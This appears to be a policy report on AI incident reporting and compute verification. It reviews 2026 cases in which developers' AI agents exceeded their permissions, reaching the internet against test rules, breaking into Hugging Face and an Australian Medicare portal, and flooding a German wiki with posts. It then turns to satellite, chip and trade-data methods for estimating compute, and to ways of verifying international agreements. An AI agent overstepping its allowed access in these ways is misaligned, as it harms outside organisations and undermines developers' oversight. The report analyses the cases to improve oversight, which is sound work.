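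## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. News of these cases first came from a victim, a prime minister, the press and, in two cases, the developers, rather than from any registry or regulator. In a related case, outside researchers found thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an almost abandoned website.

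The table follows each case from the event to publication. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Those affected heard | Public heard | Who spoke first in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack themselves; learned its source on 20 July | 16 July; source named on 21 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
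| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | – | Weeks before publication | – | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic models | Tests from April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta model | – | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Google model | A test in May | – | – | About 19 September | The press |

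Whether a duty to report to a registry would have brought a case out sooner depends mostly on when the developer itself found out.

### The victim published first

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, stopped it, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, roughly ten days after the attack began, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI didn't know this for most of those ten days, though Tom's Hardware ran the headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

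OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report published on 26 August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's agents. Nobody connected the alarm to the attack until 20 July, when the companies compared findings.

A duty to report the attack would not have revealed it any sooner. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York will impose from 2027, OpenAI could have waited until 23 July to report it.

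A registry that accepted reports from victims might have saved up to four days. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI might have recognised it sooner if they had entered it in a shared record on 16 July. This would also be two-sided reporting, with the second report coming from a victim instead of a cloud provider.

OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The alarm did come from inside OpenAI, but the company needed Hugging Face's help to link it to the attack. A week later, OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other online services. A registry's operators should expect early reports to need similar corrections.

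### The warnings in May and June

A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found a more serious problem on 5 July and shut down the system involved, but tests resumed two days later.

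Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the June alert to the registry by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

OpenAI probably would not have filed such a report. The managers responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' behaviour meant, and a company can't report a near miss it doesn't recognise. A duty to report "serious risks" would probably have failed here, since the staff on call had just judged the risk acceptable. A more specific rule would leave less to their judgement. For example, it could require developers to report every case in which an agent reaches the internet during a test that forbids it.

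Hugging Face might not have gained much from an early warning, because it had no particular reason to expect an attack. Other developers would have gained more. Anthropic and Meta both later said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and Anthropic's tests went back to April. A notice from OpenAI in June could have prompted both companies to check their own records. This is the best argument for sharing near misses to come out of 2026.

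### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to tell his government, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

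The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the breach to 10 September, when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises papers the government released in November, which allow the delay to be split into parts.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
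| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 23 September | 13 | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have known about it slightly earlier. A reporting duty could have shortened only the 29 days that then passed before OpenAI told anyone. A 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks sooner than OpenAI made one, and a 72-hour deadline would have required it by 15 August.

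Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but had since learned that it was better to inform them early, even with partial information. This is the usual argument for reporting in stages. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

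The duty to report incidents would also have needed to define them broadly. Services Australia rated the incident as "low" in impact, and OpenAI could reasonably have done the same. If the registry had covered only serious incidents, this one might never have been reported to it, even though a prime minister later raised the case at the United Nations.

Australia was responsible for the last 13 days of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia noticed it. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. A registry could help cheaply by keeping a list of officials in each country who must answer at any hour. Researchers have proposed that developers supply emergency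 contacts, and governments evidently need to do so too.

Governments may want to keep incidents quiet too. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Such secrecy can be justified while a flaw can still be exploited. But if a registry gets its incident reports through national authorities, a victim's government may delay them, just as a developer can.

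### Known and not shared

The clearest case of a developer keeping an incident to itself involved wiki posts rather than a break-in. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. They published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

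OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways nobody intended, and as similar to examples it had already shared. The Next Web points out that the posts fit neither of the obvious categories in the European Code of Practice, because they were not clearly a security breach and did no serious harm. A registry that copied those categories would therefore probably have missed the posts, even though OpenAI knew about them. The researchers could find the posts because the agents had left them on a public website, and could not have searched a private network in the same way.

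Google may also have known about its case for some time. Its test took place in May, and the company confirmed what had happened about four months later, after a press report. Anthropic published three to four months after its earliest test. If Anthropic, Google or Meta had known about its case for months, even a lenient reporting deadline would have made the case public sooner. A duty to report would have changed little for any company that discovered its case only shortly before disclosing it.

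On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for how it discloses misalignment, along with six reports. Australian officials understood from press reports that OpenAI would publish cases within six business days if they were ready and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports didn't include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month.

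It makes sense to delay publication, since a public notice could help criminals exploit a flaw before the victim has fixed it. But the victim needs to know immediately, and a registry that keeps the report confidential could receive it at the same time. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

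### Incidents nobody has found

OpenAI didn't notice the Australian breach for the first 55 days, so it had nothing to report. It found the breach by searching records of billions of agent runs, a search it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The company is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. The week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses some 7,000 specialised chips.

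A registry can't reveal what its members don't know, but its rules could require developers to search their records at set intervals and declare how much they had searched. Few small companies could afford a search on OpenAI's scale, but they could at least keep their records for a year or two, so that someone can search them if a similar case comes to light elsewhere.

The table includes only cases that came to light, and they may not be typical. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, far more than the number of publicly named victims. None of the cases comes from a Chinese developer. That might mean Chinese models have behaved better, their developers haven't looked for incidents, or nobody has told the public about them.

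The delays in the table are probably too short as well. By early December 2026, an incident from July could appear in it only if it had been disclosed within about five months. Cases that take a year to be disclosed will lengthen the average once they are added. A developer that starts searching thoroughly for incidents will also seem to have a worse record than one that doesn't, at least for a while.

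A registry could estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing reports from two independent sources. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins in a year, victims report 30, and 10 cases are on both lists. Developers have then reported a third of the cases that victims reported. If they have also reported a third of all cases, there were 120 in total, and the registry has recorded only 60. This estimate would probably be too low, because the most conspicuous break-ins are likely to be on both lists. Even so, it would give the registry some idea of its coverage, which developers' reports alone could not.

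### Singapore's pilot

By the autumn, almost everyone involved said they wanted more reporting. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for reporting or notification systems. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

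Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore proposed a small AI incident reporting pilot on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that followed up the Call for Control. Interested countries and other parties would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect "legitimate security and commercial sensitivities", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. The participants would decide on a wider framework only after finding out what worked.

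Wong wanted to hear from users as well as developers. He observed that most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them, but the governments and businesses that use the models also see failures in them. He also wanted to include near misses and other cases that existing laws don't cover.

This would fill a gap, but it wouldn't have caught most of the incidents in the table. They mainly involved models under test, which no customer was using at the time. Hugging Face and Services Australia encountered the agents as bystanders. The pilot's form should therefore be open to anyone whose systems an agent has entered, whether or not they use AI.

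Most of the reports would be about near misses. Wei and Heim cite one medical estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. They also warn that a system with too low a threshold can receive more reports than it can handle. That could easily happen with AI agents, because developers run so many of them. If one run in a million warrants a report, a billion runs produce a thousand reports. The pilot could ask for a full report on the first case of each kind and a count of the rest.

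### What aviation has besides confidential reports

Wong's model was international aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses as well as accidents. The comparison partly holds. Wei and Heim report that NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed, and it regularly warns the industry. If OpenAI's staff had had a similar system, one of them might have used it in May.

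However, NASA's confidential reporting system protects people who report mistakes but excludes accidents and crimes. A pilot who turns onto the wrong taxiway can tell NASA in confidence. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can enter the site, examine the wreckage and records, and compel witnesses to testify. The board can't fine anyone or write regulations, and Wei and Heim think this independence from regulators makes companies more willing to cooperate. International rules require the country where an accident happens to investigate it, and let the countries that built, registered or operated the aircraft take part.

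The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident in this sense, but AI has no equivalent of the board. An airline can't choose which part of a flight the board's investigators examine. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had commissioned it and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June fell outside those dates, though OpenAI, to its credit, disclosed them itself.

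Australia opened a forensic investigation of the Medicare breach and held a parliamentary inquiry. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's records, so the investigators depend heavily on what the company gives them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon instead.

American prosecutors have legal powers to demand evidence. By late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face, and other states had told the company to preserve its documents. But prosecutors look for someone to blame, and the prospect of a lawsuit discourages the candid reports that Wong wants. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. AI developers' lawyers presumably think the same way. A pilot scheme without such protection may mostly receive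 reports of incidents that are already public.

Aviation incidents also have more witnesses than AI incidents. The captain, the first officer and an air traffic controller may all see the same near miss, and any of them can report it. An AI agent can run for hours with nobody watching, and its developer may learn what it did only by searching the records weeks later. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary reporting programmes, and Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no unions.

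Confidential reports could still help companies learn from each other's small failures. But if a developer's account of a large failure was incomplete, the reports couldn't establish what happened. The participants would then need investigators with a right to see the records, or a developer willing to let outsiders choose what to examine.

### After the October meeting

Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). No government appears to have announced a start date by early December.

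In the United States, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for handling and reporting incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. A week earlier, the White House had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome one. The duty could apply to cases like the Medicare breach, in which a foreign developer's agent enters an Australian system.

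Singapore goes further with self-driving vehicles. On 4 December its transport regulator published its first quarterly report on them, which lists seven incidents, including a near miss (CNA, *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*). The report also gives the distance driven, about 189,300 kilometres from January to September, so that readers can judge whether seven is a lot. An AI registry would need a similar figure, such as the number of agent runs. The regulator uses data from the vehicles as well as reports from operators and the public, and it has ordered operators to pause testing in places where incidents occurred, a power that Wong's pilot would not give anyone.

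## What outsiders can measure without entering a site

A government that doubts an entry in an AI registry can compare it with evidence that anyone can collect without permission. SIPRI has long tracked the arms trade from open sources, and a few groups now do something similar for AI. The most productive is probably Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, which publishes databases of models, chips and data centres. Its estimate of a large data centre's power is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it can be wrong by a factor of 30 about the compute behind a secretive company's model.

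### From cooling fans to chips

An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, but it can be identified by cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use these features. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

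Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch counts and measures the fans, then estimates each unit's cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It multiplies that by the number of units and divides by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the site's IT power, the electricity available to its computers. At one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

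Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. Epoch often doesn't know the type of chip, so it usually assumes the owner installed whatever chips it was buying three months earlier.

Documents can correct the estimate from images. American developers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators and include blueprints. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

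The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using such comparisons, so it may be less accurate at a new site. Across all its methods, Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

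It has made bigger mistakes, such as first estimating 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its cooling model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, though a single site can hold tens of thousands of chips.

In September 2026 the largest site on Epoch AI's list was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had a capacity of about 946 MW. By November an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Abilene was third with 824 MW. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 could have between about 680 and 1,320 MW, and outsiders can't be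 sure how the three sites rank.

### A site in Inner Mongolia

Satellites can also observe countries that have signed no agreement. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traced a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from cleared land in October 2023 to an estimated 170 MW in August 2026. It counted a building as operating when its structure was complete and its cooling fans were turning. Turning fans leave coloured smears in some satellite images because the cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers were further signs of operation.

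The researchers estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured by combined peak speed. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch relied partly on information from China to predict when the next building would open, using a local government announcement and a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area's server racks. Officials who wanted to hide the site's growth could stop publishing this information. The estimates also change as researchers learn more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the Horinger figure fell from 184 to 170 MW on 6 November, when the latest high-resolution image was eleven weeks old.

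On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. Epoch generally leaves out sites that will have less than about 100 MW when complete, though it sets a lower limit outside the United States. It acknowledges that small sites could add up to a lot of computing power.

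The research firm SemiAnalysis also has a tracking model that uses satellite images, but it sells the model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The paper adds that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes Epoch's work harder to repeat.

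The earlier calculation of how far to believe a report of "none" assumed that outsiders would detect half of all hidden training runs. Epoch's 46 per cent doesn't support that assumption. Companies or journalists had already announced many of the sites it found, and a state hiding a training run wouldn't announce the site. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models it trains.

### Following the chips

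A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, and many report their revenue to investors. Epoch AI combines financial reports with analysts' estimates to calculate how many chips each company has sold. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (AI chips that Google uses), equal to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

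Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
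| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over time, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips among the AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest, presumably because it relied mostly on a few large sites of its own in 2025.

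Trade statistics can reveal chips that a seller didn't declare. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls the gap "consistent with" the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. As with arms returns, the mismatch may have an innocent cause.

A count of China's chips doesn't show how they are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues that to enforce existing policies and learn how people get around them, American officials need something like a know-your-customer rule, which makes sellers identify their buyers.

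### How much compute a model took

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate training compute with the formula given earlier, six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise they can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the example of an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip could perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

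If neither kind of detail is available, Epoch can estimate the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This works best for models built with similarly efficient methods, because a developer with more efficient methods will seem to have used more compute than it did.

Epoch gives each estimate one of three labels. It is 90 per cent sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

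Estimates for closed models, whose developers keep training details secret, can rest on very little evidence. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 and marked the figure speculative. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too wide to determine whether the model exceeded the European or Californian threshold.

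No outside estimate of training compute with a documented method appears to exist for closed frontier models released in 2026, although commentators have guessed at some. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI listed was still that of Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch had projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only announced models whose compute it can estimate, so it may never be able to check that projection.

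The best recent information came from a developer, Anthropic. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training, and often considerably less. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Outsiders have no good way to test Anthropic's statement.

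### Checking one declared run

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because the press has reported how many chips trained it and where. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that OpenAI used 100,000 chips at Abilene for 90 to 120 days, though it gives no source for the duration. 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, citing Axios, puts the number at more than 100,000. Suppose OpenAI had told a registry that it used 100,000 chips for 100 days.

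The calculation assumes Nvidia GB200 chips in racks of 72 that draw 140 kW each, the figures in Infobae's power estimate. Other computing equipment adds 14 per cent, as in Epoch's model. Each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40 per cent.

chip-days = 100,000 × 100 = 10 million

training compute = 10 million × 86,400 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

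IT power = 100,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW × 1.14 ≈ 222 MW

Abilene had about 824 MW in November, so the declaration is plausible. The site may have been smaller during training, but the run would need only about 310 MW including cooling and other overheads, roughly what two of the site's buildings can supply.

If utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent and training took 90 to 120 days, Astra's training compute was between 1.2 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This rough outside estimate relies on an unsourced training duration and assumes that the whole cluster trained only this model throughout.

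The same assumptions can test other declarations for a 100-day run at Abilene.

| Declared compute | Chip-days | Chips needed | IT power needed | Possible with 824 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 580,000 | 5,800 | 13 MW | Yes, with under 2 per cent of the site |
| 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 million | 100,000 | 222 MW | Yes, with about 27 per cent |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 116 million | 1.16 million | 2,570 MW | No |

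The largest claim fails even if utilisation is 50 per cent and the site has 1.4 times the power capacity Epoch estimates. The check is less decisive for claims near the site's limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects a future training run to use 400,000 chips. By the same arithmetic, these would need about 890 MW, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Abilene but well within its margin of error.

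A developer that wants to avoid attention will understate its compute, and then the check is almost useless. If OpenAI had declared only 10²⁶ FLOP, Abilene could have supported 64 training runs of that size at once. Outsiders could not tell whether the remaining chips were training a secret model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) similarly calculated that the largest site at the time could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

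Measuring the electricity a site actually uses would help only a little. As Ansari points out, outsiders can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

The 13 MW in the table is also a problem for anyone looking for hidden sites, because it is about an eighth of the size at which Epoch normally starts to list a data centre. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a site too small for Epoch's list could supply as much training compute as most of the year's Claude models needed. Its owner would still have to know Anthropic's methods, which probably took far more computing power to develop.

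### Testing released models

Outsiders can measure what a model can do without knowing how its developer trained it. Once a company sells access to a model, anyone can give it the same tests as competing models. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on this index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but that Fable was better at software engineering.

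Epoch's index is the strongest outside evidence on relevance, and it doesn't have the weakness of a registry in which each company picks its own tests. But a high score doesn't mean a model can do office work as well as an employee is expected to. In November, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led the index.

Outsiders can test a model only once the developer grants access, which may be months after the developer starts using it internally. The public version may also have safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so its answers can understate what the developer's staff could do with the model.

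### People who work there

Employees can tell outsiders what a site's chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six main ways to verify an AI agreement, and treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could introduce them quickly. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

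Leaks sometimes reach outsiders without any programme. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, spoke in detail about his company's computers, the training of its models and the quality of Huawei's chips. It compares his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and other public sources. A leak can therefore be more than hearsay if it is specific enough to check.

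Leaks from employees are irregular, and an employee may know about only one project or have a grievance. In a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners, the most important secrets are the least likely to leak.

### What stays out of sight

Outsiders can't count the models that a company uses only in-house, but in the autumn of 2026 they learned something about one because OpenAI chose to publish a graph of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. The graph included an internal model that was ahead of GPT-6.2, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It covered only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite nearly three years of improvements between them, so a registry that recorded only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

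Satellites also can't detect better algorithms. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use large amounts of compute on experiments to find more efficient ways of training. Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An observer who counted only final training runs might have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

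The share of research that AI systems do themselves is harder still to measure. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Outsiders could hardly have known this without data from OpenAI. The figure also measures how much the agents ran, though researchers may throw away most of what the agents produce.

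Small runs go unnoticed because they fit into small buildings, and a developer could split a larger run across several of them. The developer could also hide the larger run at a big commercial site. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a large data centre with an unknown customer is normal.

### Whether a registry would add anything

There is a reasonable case that a registry would add little to outside monitoring, which doesn't require countries to sign an agreement and covers Chinese sites that a registry might never list. Outsiders can already estimate the facts they are best able to check, such as the size of a large data centre, without a declaration. A dishonest developer could lie about the rest, and as the earlier calculation showed, a declaration of "none" that is easy to fake adds almost nothing to outside monitoring. On this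 view, governments would do better to buy more satellite images and hire people to study them.

Developers that answered honestly, however, would give a registry information that outsiders can't measure well. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4's training compute spans nearly a factor of a thousand, and a truthful entry of "1 to 3 × 10²⁶" would narrow it to a factor of three. A registry could also show who uses which data centre, since contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret. Even the check on Astra was possible only because someone had disclosed the number of chips and their location.

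The sceptics are right about secret government programmes. I think the case for a registry is stronger for commercial developers in countries that punish false statements, provided its entries can be checked against the available evidence. A total in FLOP can't be compared with a satellite image, so each entry should also list the site, the type and number of chips, and the dates of the training run.

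## What verification would add for AI, and what it would cost

The invented registry entry for Example Labs left 7 million chip-hours unexplained. At the rate in the European Commission's example, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a second model above the EU's threshold. The registry's keeper can only ask the company about the unexplained hours. An inspector could demand the logs of the experiments the company says it abandoned, rerun part of one to check the recorded result, and question the engineers separately.

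The inspector would also look for computers that the entry leaves out. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors check that the developer produced a model as it says it did, and that the model has the properties the developer claims, such as a test score. They also account for all other activity in the known data centres and check that there are no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch 90 per cent of violations in the first three tasks but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the state can keep its risk of being caught to 20 per cent by hiding a data centre.

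The plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking anything smaller would intrude on ordinary businesses and even home computers. Training the distilled student model described earlier would take only about 1,300 chips for 100 days, so it could easily go unchecked.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle serve all four tasks, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

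### Chips, cables and power meters

The first layer is the AI chip, which could record its own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which runs a job in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read. Outsiders could analyse the chip's records without seeing the model, and would seldom need to enter the building. But both governments would have to trust a chip that one of them may have helped design. Comparing a chip's circuits with its published design might reveal a hidden back door, though Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Owners might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

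Ansari describes several ways to make a chip count its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A sturdier design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

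The second layer consists of network taps, devices on the cables that can copy the data chips constantly exchange while training a model together. Inspectors can then compare this traffic with the declared job. Existing data centres could install taps, although the strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Both sides would have to vet the devices, since a tap that can check a training run might also leak the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want to run the analysis on small computer clusters that both sides can physically guard. Researchers still have to work out how to tell from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared job.

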